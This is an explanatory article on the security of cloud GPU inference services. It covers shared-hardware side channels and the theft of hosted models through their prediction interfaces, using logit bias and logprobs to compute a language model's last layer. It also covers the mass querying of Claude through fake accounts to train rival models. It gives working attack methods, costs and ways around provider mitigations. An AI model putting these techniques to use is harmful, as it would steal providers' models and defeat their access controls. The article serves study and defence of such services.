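# Cloud GPU inference as an attack surface for deployed deep-learning models

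## How a model is served from a cloud GPU, and who can attack it

In cloud GPU inference, a company runs trained machine-learning models on graphics processing units (GPUs) in a data centre for customers who reach the models over a network. Inference means using a trained model to produce an output, such as an answer to a text or a label for a photograph. Customers of these inference services do not need their own GPUs and usually never hold a copy of the model.

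Serving a model from a cloud GPU lets outsiders send inputs to a valuable program, and it often puts data from several unrelated users on one machine. A system's attack surface is the set of points where an outsider can interact with it. For an inference service, it consists of the model itself, which anyone with an account can query, and the software, memory and hardware that run it.

### The path of a request

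Language models have the most complex serving path. *Inside vLLM*, by Gordic, describes it using the August 2025 code of vLLM, an open-source inference engine (the software that schedules requests and runs the model on the GPU). A user's program sends a prompt to the provider's web server, with settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The server splits the prompt into tokens, the word fragments that the model works on, and gives the request an identifier. A large service runs many copies of the model, and a load balancer picks one. In vLLM, the load balancer multiplies the number of requests waiting at each copy by four, adds the number already running, and picks the copy with the lowest score.

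The request joins a queue at the chosen copy, and the scheduler admits it in order of arrival or priority. The GPU first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, a phase called prefill. It then makes one pass through the model for each further token, a phase called decode. Every pass needs two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token. The engine stores these in GPU memory, in the KV cache, instead of computing them again. The cache grows with every token until the request ends. vLLM allocates the memory in blocks of 16 tokens, so a 17-token prompt takes two blocks. *Vesta* (2026) describes a system in which a single 64,000-token request takes 10 gigabytes of KV cache, or roughly 160 kilobytes per token.

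A decode pass must load all of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory, whether it computes one token or a hundred. Engines therefore process many requests together in a batch. Older engines fixed the batch at the start, which wasted capacity because some answers are much longer than others. *Geometry-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Serving* (2026) describes the replacement, continuous batching, which lets finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones enter it after any decoding step.

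Batching in vLLM matters for security because the engine joins all the texts in a batch into one long sequence. It relies on correct position numbers and attention masks, which limit the tokens the model can look back at, to keep customers' texts apart, with no physical separation between them. Customers in the same batch also affect each other's waiting times. A bigger batch makes each step slower for everyone in it, and if the pool of memory blocks runs out, the engine can evict a lower-priority request and recompute it later.

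Each pass ends in logits, the raw scores that the model gives every possible next token. The engine turns them into probabilities, samples a token, converts it to text and, if the user asked for streaming, sends it back immediately. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches its length limit. The interface can also return the token probabilities and the number of tokens used.

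The memory blocks then go back to the pool, but their contents stay until the engine needs the space. vLLM labels each full block with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the block's tokens and the previous block's hash. When a later prompt begins with the same text, the engine reuses the matching blocks and skips that part of prefill. This reuse is called prefix caching or prompt caching, and it is on by default in vLLM. An operator can mix a secret value, a cache salt, into the first hash so that only requests with the same salt can share blocks. Without a salt, a prompt gets its first token sooner if someone else has recently sent it. Security researchers call such an unintended signal about another party's computation a side channel.

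GPU memory is far too small to keep the caches of all finished requests, so production systems, as *Vesta* describes them, move the caches to the server's main memory, where GPUs on other servers can also fetch them. Some deployments run prefill and decode on separate machines and pass the KV cache between them through a dedicated storage service. Traces of a prompt can therefore remain in several places after the user has read the answer.

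Serving an image classifier takes fewer steps. The service resizes the picture, runs the model once and returns a label, often with a confidence score. It keeps no KV cache, though the engine may still batch pictures from different users.

### Who shares what

Providers share hardware because GPUs are expensive and often idle. According to Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing programs over servers, allots GPUs only in whole numbers, so a program that needs a tenth of a GPU still occupies all of it. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes small speech models that occupy entire GPUs while using a fraction of the memory.

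In the simplest form of sharing, many customers send requests to one copy of a model. They all use the same weights, so each extra customer needs little more than the memory for their text. Only the engine's bookkeeping separates their data: the table that assigns memory blocks to requests, the attention masks, and the cache salt if the operator has set one.

Customers can also run their own programs on a shared GPU. Under time-slicing, the programs take turns. An administrator sets how many shares a GPU has (four in NVIDIA's sample configuration), and Kubernetes allocates them as if they were separate GPUs. NVIDIA states in *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* that there is "no memory or fault-isolation between replicas", but Google Cloud says the same mechanism isolates address spaces, performance and errors in software. On memory, the two are probably describing different things. Each program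 has its own address space, so ordinary instructions cannot reach another program's data, but nothing divides up the physical memory, and Google Cloud itself warns that time-sharing enforces no memory limit. On faults, the two contradict each other, and it is safer for customers to assume that a fault in one program can affect the others.

NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a GPU at the same time. Each has its own address space, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a fatal fault in one program affects every program on that GPU, and MPS accepts no new work there until they have all exited. Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite this as a reason operators avoid MPS in clusters with many tenants (customers of the provider), and propose software to contain the memory faults. By default, an MPS server serves one Linux user. An operator can let it serve several,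 but then all clients appear as root and write to the same log files. NVIDIA advises doing this only where isolation between users can safely be disregarded, so it is unsuitable for unrelated tenants.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into as many as seven partitions. According to NVIDIA (2021), the smallest partition on the 40-gigabyte A100 has an eighth of the memory and a seventh of the computing units. Each partition gets its own ports on the chip's internal crossbar, L2 cache banks, memory controllers and address lines to memory. A tenant who floods one partition with memory traffic should not slow down the others, and NVIDIA promises cloud providers that one client cannot affect another's work or scheduling. This promise against interference does not rule out one tenant learning about another through parts of the machine not listed here.

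Workloads in the same MIG partition can also share hardware, because an operator can divide the partition into compute instances, which have their own computing units but share memory, or run time-slicing or MPS inside it. Isolation does not have to reduce speed. In NVIDIA's tests on a voice pipeline, MIG handled about 1.00 requests per second per GPU, compared with about 0.76 for time-slicing. Time-slicing remains attractive because it works on older GPUs and does not limit a GPU to seven users.

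Customers also share the server that houses the GPU. A container is a group of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest, with its own files and its own view of the machine. All containers on a server use the same operating-system kernel and GPU driver, so a flaw in either can expose every customer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a smaller program called the hypervisor separates it from the hardware. To break out of a virtual machine, an attacker usually needs a flaw in the hypervisor or in a device that the hypervisor passes through to the virtual machine.

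A customer can also rent the whole server. No other customer's code then runs on the machine, though the provider still controls the building, the network and the administrative software. Renting the whole server does not isolate the model's users from one another. If a firm runs a public chatbot on a dedicated server, all its users share one engine, and only the engine's bookkeeping keeps their requests separate.

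### The study that made neighbours a threat

*Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud* (Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues, 2009) showed that cloud customers have to trust one another as well as the provider. The attacks were on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, and assumed an honest provider and a malicious customer with no special privileges. The attacker first had to get a virtual machine onto the victim's server. Amazon's internal network addresses followed the data-centre zone and the type of machine, so the researchers could work out roughly where a target was, and EC2 tended to place machines launched around the same time on the same servers. The researchers started a target of their own, launched 20 virtual machines from another account within five minutes, and reached the target's server in 12 of 30 attempts. At ten cents an hour per machine, an attempt cost a few dollars.

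The researchers then extracted information through the processor's cache, a small fast memory that the virtual machines on a server use in turn. The attacker fills the cache with its own data, waits until the hypervisor gives the processor to another virtual machine, and then times how long it takes to read the data back. A slow read means that the other virtual machine has been busy and has pushed the attacker's data out. On live EC2 servers, this was enough to confirm that a target was on the same machine and to estimate how much traffic a neighbouring website received. The websites and their visitors were the researchers' own. The researchers also built covert channels, which are side channels that two cooperating programs deliberately use to pass messages, and reached about 0.2 bits per second through the cache. That is very slow, but covert channels serve mainly as evidence that a leak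 exists.

The most alarming result came from a laboratory machine set up to resemble EC2, where the attacker detected when a user in another virtual machine pressed a key, missing 5% of keystrokes, with a resolution of about 13 milliseconds. Earlier work had shown that such timings help to recover passwords. On EC2 itself, the method would have worked only while attacker and victim were taking turns on the same processor core, which the researchers estimated happened about a quarter of the time. They did not steal any cryptographic keys.

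Amazon responded in a security bulletin on 17 September 2009, saying it was rolling out safeguards against the mapping technique. It called the side-channel attacks hypothetical because they were done in a laboratory configured differently from EC2. That was a fair description of the keystroke experiment but not of the cache measurements, which the researchers had also made on EC2.

Ristenpart and colleagues doubted that anyone could find and close every side channel. They recommended letting customers pay for machines that run nobody else's programs, and calculated that the extra cost for any one machine type need never exceed the price of one physical server. GPU clouds now sell the same kind of shared machines, and a trained model is one of the things on them worth stealing.

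### Five positions for an attacker

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can see and do, and what the defender assumes is safe. Five attacker positions cover most cases for an inference service.

- A querier has an account, sends inputs of any kind, and sees the answers, how long they took and what they cost. Anyone with a payment card can usually become one.
- A supplier of an input writes a web page, a document or an image that somebody else's request will carry to the model. This attacker may have no account at all, and the victim is the person who made the request.
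- A network observer sits on the path between user and provider, for example at an internet provider or on the same wireless network. Encryption hides the text from this attacker, but the size and timing of the packets remain visible.
- A co-tenant rents part of the same hardware and runs code of its own there. Ristenpart and colleagues distinguished co-tenants who want any victim they can get from those who pursue one in particular, which takes more time and money.
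- The operator of the host controls the hypervisor or kernel underneath the customer's program. This may be the provider's staff, or an intruder who has taken over the provider's administrative software. The 2009 study excluded this attacker by assumption.

Attackers also differ in their aims. *Serverless AI Security* (Pathade, Dhimam and colleagues, 2026) lists causing wrong predictions, stealing the model or its data, exposing individuals in the training data, and causing disruption, which includes running up the victim's bill. A co-tenant and a querier can both try to steal the weights, but by different routes.

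Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. With white-box access, they have the weights and architecture and can calculate exactly how a small change in the input would change the output. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and see outputs, though an interface that returns token probabilities reveals far more per query than one that returns only text. Attackers can have different access to different parts of a service. If a provider hosts a model whose weights are public, anyone who queries it has white-box access to the model but black-box access to the system around it. Because vLLM is open source, attackers can also test attacks against the engine on their own machines before trying them on the real service.

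### What an inference service takes for granted

The security of the whole arrangement depends on eight assumptions. Attackers or researchers have put every one of them to the test.

1. Outputs do not reveal weights. A provider that sells answers and keeps the model secret relies on the answers never adding up to the model, or to a working copy of it. A querier can test this with nothing but an account and a budget.
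2. One account is one user. Rate limits and bans apply to accounts, and accounts are easy to get. EC2 allowed each account 20 machines at a time, and Ristenpart and colleagues launched 38 at once by using two.
3. The model sees the input the user saw. Somebody who uploads a picture expects the model to receive what is on the screen, and expects a small change that no person would notice to make no difference.
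4. A request's cost is bounded. Providers set prices and plan capacity on this basis, and engines enforce part of it with length limits. vLLM can also split long prompts into chunks, because a single very long one could otherwise occupy a whole step and hold up everyone else's.
5. One user's request does not affect another's. Inside a shared engine this depends on masks, block tables and hashes all being right. It already fails for speed, since requests in a batch slow each other down, and what remains is the hope that speed gives nothing important away.
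6. Hardware partitions do not leak. A tenant on one MIG partition relies on a tenant on the next one learning nothing, which is more than NVIDIA's promise about work and scheduling covers.
7. Memory keeps what was written. The weights, and the tables that record whose memory is whose, should change only when a program with permission changes them.
8. The host is trustworthy. Every protection above runs on a machine that somebody else administers, and a customer who rejects this assumption needs hardware that can keep secrets from its own operator.

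## Computing a hosted model's last layer from its answers

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a hosted model's answers can reveal its weights, and that for simple models working them out takes little more than school algebra. (Ristenpart, the first author of the 2009 study of Amazon's cloud, was one of them.)

Their easiest target was logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a total s, and turns s into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Anyone who sees p can recover s = log(p/(1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in which only the weights and the constant are unknown. A model with n features has n + 1 unknowns, so n + 1 random queries are almost always enough to solve for all of them.

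The researchers trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted models for customers, and then extracted them through the prediction interface. Extracting two logistic regressions from Amazon took 650 and 1,485 queries, and the longer attack lasted two and a half minutes. BigML served decision trees, which have no equation to solve. The researchers instead identified each path through a tree by the distinctive confidence score at its end, and mapped the tree by varying the inputs. This took 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for the other. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. BigML charged between 10 cents and 5 dollars per thousand predictions, so extracting the larger tree would have cost about 40 cents to 20 dollars.

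One countermeasure is to return only the predicted label and hide the confidence score. Tramèr and colleagues tested label-only attacks against this defense. For several kinds of model, the attacks still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the scores did not prevent theft, and providers of language models ran into the same problem eight years later.

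### Why the scores span so few dimensions

Later researchers extended exact extraction to small neural networks. Their methods needed very precise outputs, inputs the attacker could change by tiny amounts, and a particular type of activation function (the non-linear step between layers). Language models meet none of these conditions and are far larger. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, avoided these obstacles by starting at the output end and solving for only the last layer.

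A language model's earlier layers turn the prompt into a hidden state h, a list of d numbers, where d is the model's hidden size, or width. The last layer multiplies h by a matrix W, which has d columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary. The result, z = Wh, contains one logit per token. The vocabulary is much larger than d. The original LLaMA models, whose weights are public, have vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden sizes from 4,096 to 8,192, and GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

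Every logit vector is therefore a weighted sum of the same d columns of W, with the entries of h as the weights. If an attacker sends N prompts and puts the logit vectors side by side in a matrix Q, then Q = WH, where the columns of H are the N hidden states. The rank of Q, meaning the number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed d, however many prompts the attacker sends.

If a model has hidden dimension d = 2, a vocabulary of four tokens, and a last-layer matrix W with rows (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (1,−1), then three prompts with hidden states (1,0), (0,1) and (2,3) produce the logit vectors (1,0,1,1), (0,1,1,−1) and (2,3,5,−1). The third is twice the first plus three times the second, and any further logit vector would also be a combination of the first two. The attacker sees only the logit vectors, finds that only two are linearly independent, and concludes that d = 2.

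Real outputs contain rounding errors, so no vector is an exact combination of the others. The attacker instead computes the singular values of Q, which measure how far the data extend in each independent direction. The attacker then sorts them by size and looks for the sharpest proportional drop. In the small example, the values are about 6.5, 1.7 and 0. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues saw no drop until they had sent more than 2,048 prompts, because until then every new vector added a direction. The drop then appeared at 2,047, one less than the true size. For five of the six open models tested, the estimate was within one of the true size. The estimate for the sixth, GPT-2 Small, was 757 instead of 768, because at normal numerical precision its hidden states use only 757 directions.

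The same calculation nearly gives W itself. It outputs WG, where G is an invertible d-by-d matrix that the attacker does not know. The attacker cannot determine G from the answers, because a model with last layer WG and hidden states G⁻¹h produces exactly the same logits as the original. In the example, suppose we double the first column of W and halve the first number of every hidden state. The rows of W become (2,0), (0,1), (2,1) and (2,−1), the third prompt's hidden state becomes (1,3), and its logits are still (2,3,5,−1).

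The attacker knows which logit vectors the model can produce and can convert any full logit vector back into a hidden state, but only in their own coordinates, not the model's. They therefore cannot read off a single true weight. For OpenAI's babbage-002, which has a vocabulary of 101,281 tokens and a hidden size of 1,536, the unknown matrix G has about 2.4 million entries, compared with 156 million in W. Carlini and colleagues proved that two transformers (the standard design for language models) with different last layers can give identical answers to every prompt, so more queries cannot fully determine G.

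### Getting full logits from an interface that hid them

No commercial provider the researchers knew of returned full logit vectors, but OpenAI's interface returned the log probabilities (logprobs) of the five most likely tokens on request. To ban a word or force a format, customers could also set a logit bias, a number the service adds to a chosen token's logit. Google's interface for PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack.

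Logit bias and top-five logprobs each look harmless alone, but a large bias pushes any token into the top five, where its logprob becomes visible, and the attacker can subtract the bias afterwards. A logprob equals the logit minus a constant that depends on all the logits, so this constant changes whenever the bias does. The researchers kept one common token visible in every query and measured the others relative to it, which cancelled the constant. They then rebuilt the whole logit vector by working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time. Finding only the hidden size takes far fewer queries than recovering the layer, because any fixed set of slightly more than d tokens has the same rank as the full vocabulary, so the attacker can skip most tokens.

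OpenAI gave permission in advance for attacks on five of its models.

| Model | Hidden size | Queries to find the size | Cost of the size | Cost of the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
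| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the full layer only from ada and babbage. With the best-fitting G, the typical error per weight was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised layer. They could also tell from the collected scores which of two common normalisation methods ada and babbage used, because only one of them removes a dimension from the hidden state.

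Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently and estimated GPT-3.5's undisclosed width in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from a slightly later version of gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only push the count up. They then guessed that the model had about 7 billion active parameters, because known models of that width have about that many. They measured only the drop and inferred the width and parameter count from how people usually build models.

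### What the providers changed

According to the researchers' web post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on the interfaces of commercial chatbots. They notified providers in December. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias option, so the attack never applied to its models.

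Both companies restricted the use of logit bias in combination with logprobs. At OpenAI, the bias still affects which token the model picks but no longer changes the returned logprobs. Some customers found out when their code stopped working, as the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* shows.

The change made the attack more expensive but not impossible. An attacker who can set a bias can search for the smallest one that makes a given token overtake the most likely token. That bias equals the difference between the two tokens' logits, so the attack needs no logprobs. The most precise version that Carlini and colleagues built took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 before the change. Finlayson and colleagues, assuming an older and slower search method, estimated that recovering the output space of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost about $16,400 without logprobs and about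 $500 with them.

Carlini and colleagues thought that removing the logit bias would stop the attack, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without it. But customers use the logit bias to control what a model writes, and a list of banned tokens, though safe, would give them only part of that control. A provider can also make the attack measure the wrong width. Carlini and colleagues added extra columns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small and fed them random noise, which made the model look 1,024 wide instead of 768.

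Adding noise to the scores is the other obvious defence, but it is hard to do well. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) tests several kinds of noise. If the provider adds the same noise to every answer, the rank barely changes. If it draws fresh noise each time, the attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the answers, and about 40 repetitions were enough in the paper's experiments. Random noise sorted into the same order as the logits should preserve quality, but it still left a drop at the true hidden size. The version that resisted the attacks computes the noise from the hidden state with a secret key. The same prompt then always gets the same noise, so averaging removes nothing, and different prompts get noise that looks unrelated. Boyle and colleagues also reshape the logits first so that the noise rarely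 changes the top token. They report that this withstood every attack they tried and kept output quality high, though attacks they did not try might still succeed.

### What interfaces return now

Boyle and colleagues note that major models no longer accept the specific queries used in 2024. However, many services still return log probabilities (logprobs). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports a test of all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Azure and Fireworks AI returned five per token, xAI returned eight, and the others returned 20. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists up to 20 per token from OpenAI, DeepSeek, and Cloudflare's hosted version of Moonshot's Kimi model. According to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and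 Consistency* (2026), Google returns logprobs through Vertex AI, its cloud platform, but not through the native Gemini interface.

OpenAI's support for logprobs has varied by model. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, users report that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, have returned no logprobs since o1-preview, including gpt-5. The poster of *GPT-5.1/5.2* got logprobs from both models by turning reasoning off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reports that the same request had begun to fail on GPT-5.2, and a reply describes errors on the GPT-5.4 series as well. These are all customer reports, and some of the failures may be bugs.

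Logprobs alone do not make the 2024 attack possible again. The attack needs scores for the same d or more tokens across many prompts, and the list of the 20 most likely tokens changes with every prompt. The bias lets an attacker choose the tokens, and OpenAI's help page still documents it, with values from −100 to 100. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes how a user of OpenAI's interface can still find the logprob of any token by searching over the bias. By the rank argument, the scores of d tokens contain nearly everything in the full vector. The paper uses them to reconstruct a prompt that an application's owner has hidden from its users, not to compute the last layer.

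Other recent work recovers facts about a model without access to its weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on hosted models, describes LLMmap, a tool that can tell apart 42 model versions, some of them closed, with over 95% accuracy after only eight exchanges. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) recovers the size of the squares into which a vision-language model divides an image, and uses it to build inputs that make that family of models fail.

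An attacker could remove most of the remaining ambiguity in W by using a normalisation step that nearly all current models apply just before the last layer. This step scales the hidden state to a fixed length, so the hidden states lie on a sphere, which W stretches into an ellipsoid. Working out the ellipsoid's exact shape reduces the unknown G to a rotation or reflection, which in the two-dimensional example means one unknown angle instead of four unknown numbers. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden size of 64. They calculated that, at September 2025 prices, the queries alone would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like gpt-4-turbo. They also estimated, by an extrapolation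 they call very rough, that the fitting would then take thousands of years for the 70-billion-parameter model. They see this difficulty as useful because a provider could prove that an output came from its model by showing that the scores lie on an ellipsoid nobody else can compute.

### Exact recovery and working copies

The last layer may be of little use on its own. It holds about 131 million weights in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, or 2% of the total, and only 0.4% of the weights in the 65-billion version. Carlini and colleagues wrote that learning the layer appeared to have no immediate practical consequences. Finlayson and colleagues went further in 2024, arguing that providers need not change their interfaces, because knowing a model's width doesn't help competitors improve their own models and gives customers a way to check whether a provider has quietly swapped the model.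 The method also doesn't extend to the layer before, because it relies on the last step being purely linear, and a single non-linear step breaks it.

An attacker can't steal a whole model with only its last layer, but the layer is still useful. Its width helps estimate the model's size, which OpenAI was keeping secret. Knowing the output space also reduces the number of calls that later attacks need. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each further full output takes about 800 calls instead of 25,000. One attacker can pay for the first step and publish the result for others to use in later attacks, such as reconstructing hidden prompts. A co-tenant on the same hardware may be able to learn layer sizes from the machine itself, without computing the layer from the model's answers.

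Someone who wants a competing product needs the model's behaviour and has little use for its true weights. Researchers therefore distinguish exact extraction, which recovers parameters, from functional extraction, which trains a substitute model on the target's answers until the two behave alike. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, use "fidelity" to mean how closely the substitute matches the target. When the target is simple, an attack can recover both its parameters and its behaviour. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regressions exactly, so the copies also behaved identically, while their label-only attacks produced close matches.

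For a large language model, exact and functional extraction differ greatly in what the attacker gets and in what the provider can do about it. Exact extraction gives a number that OpenAI could confirm as right or wrong, and it stops at a mathematical limit. Functional extraction gives an approximation that may be good at some tasks and poor at others, but it has no such limit and needs only the text of the answers. *JudgeStealer* (2026) cites an early example called Model Leeching, in which the attackers wrote prompts for one task, collected ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers, and trained a much smaller model on them. Restricting logprobs and logit bias does not prevent functional extraction, because it uses only the answers, which customers pay for. Functional extraction is also the method behind the mass querying of Anthropic's Claude models to train rivals.

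## Mass querying of Claude to train rival models

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude language models, accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities by asking it questions. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

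### Training one model on another's answers

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original technique, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives every possible next token. Users of hosted models cannot see all of those probabilities, so distillation now usually means sending the teacher prompts, saving its answers, and training the student to predict those answers token by token. With enough prompt-answer pairs for one kind of task, the student picks up much of the teacher's skill at it.

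*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to use a stronger model to train another, called the student. The stronger model can write new training problems and solutions, reveal its step-by-step reasoning, clean errors out of existing data, and grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The grades determine what the student learns even if it never imitates the stronger model's writing.

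Querying Claude at scale to train a rival model requires no flaw in the service and violates only the contract. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models, and the company does not sell access in China.

### What the three companies collected

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, almost four fifths of the total. It concentrated on coding and on agents, programs that let a model carry out a task in many steps using other software. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, collected over 3.4 million exchanges on similar subjects, plus data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek collected just over 150,000, less than 1% of the total.

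DeepSeek, for example, used some prompts to have Claude grade answers against a rubric. In others, it gave Claude a finished answer and asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it, which produces reasoning data without access to Claude's actual reasoning. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

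To get around the ban on sales to China, the companies bought access from proxy services that resell Western models through large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

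### Why a limit per account catches little

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, for a total of sixteen million. Anthropic did not say how long the campaigns lasted, but a programmer whose coding agent calls the model at every step could easily send that many requests in a few days. Usage also varied widely. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

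Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave daily figures. A campaign by the Chinese technology company Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts, fewer than six per account per day. No usable per-account limit would have stopped Moonshot. A cap of 100 exchanges a day would have raised Alibaba's costs by forcing it to use about 30,000 accounts, but the proxy networks have that many, and the cap would also restrict honest programmers.

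Anthropic looks for coordination between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning. Any customer might send such a prompt once, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill, suggest that somebody is building a training set.

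This works only if the defender can see all the accounts. Customers can also reach Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Amazon promises not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. CNAS points out that this promise may keep Anthropic from seeing a campaign there at all. If a distiller splits the work between several clouds, each company sees only part of it.

### How far the evidence goes

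The February disclosure is Anthropic's description of its own logs, which it did not publish. The company has an interest in the outcome, since it is accusing competitors and the same post argues for keeping export controls on advanced chips.

The request counts are the most secure part of Anthropic's accusation, though proxies that mix in other customers' traffic make even these uncertain. Identifying who sent the requests is harder because proxies hide the sender. Anthropic cites IP addresses, request metadata, and in some cases other companies that saw the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, which would be strong evidence if accurate. For MiniMax, it relied on similar technical indicators and checked the timing against the company's public product plans, though the timing alone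 would prove little. Anthropic's claim that the companies trained on the answers is an inference, mostly from what the prompts asked for.

Other organisations have made similar accusations. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Google described a campaign of over 100,000 prompts without naming the culprit. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which names six companies, including the three from February, and says they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". Its details need care, because it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and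 Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025.

When TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three companies had responded publicly to the February accusations or replied to reporters. In October, Anthropic repeated its accusations against Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, and Zhipu did not immediately respond to Reuters.

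### Theft or ordinary practice

Distillation itself is normal, and Anthropic distils its own large models into smaller ones. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on text from stronger models is arguably the most useful everyday method in the field. He adds that American academics do it too, and that providers had taken no action against smaller developers who broke the same terms.

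Lambert also doubts that the February campaigns mattered much. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For the other two companies he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. But a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning needs the student's own attempts, which no other model can supply. He thinks Anthropic's concern is fair but doesn't see distillation as a crucial factor in these companies' success.

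CNAS disagrees, arguing that firms in such a competitive market would not go to this trouble unless it helped them. It also compares the total with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples that DeepSeek reportedly used to train its R1 model, and says that even a third of the total would be orders of magnitude larger. But a third of Lambert's range is only 8 to 21 times as much as R1's examples, and DeepSeek's actual share, by the same arithmetic, is 1.5 to 4 billion tokens, which is less than R1's examples. CNAS concedes that a proper measurement would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, and that outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

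Other critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries, and that it faced a separate case over scraping Reddit. This weakens Anthropic's claim that training on other people's work without permission is wrong, but it does not excuse the fake identities and stolen payment cards that Anthropic says the proxies used. A company that bought access under its own name to train a rival model would break the terms of service without deceiving anyone.

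The US government has largely taken the AI companies' side. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The day before, a House committee had unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish those responsible. By July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026), Trump administration officials had threatened sanctions on Chinese companies. Anthropic had announced no lawsuits when Lichtenberg wrote on 24 February.

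### Larger campaigns and hidden reasoning

The campaigns grew after the disclosure. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July |
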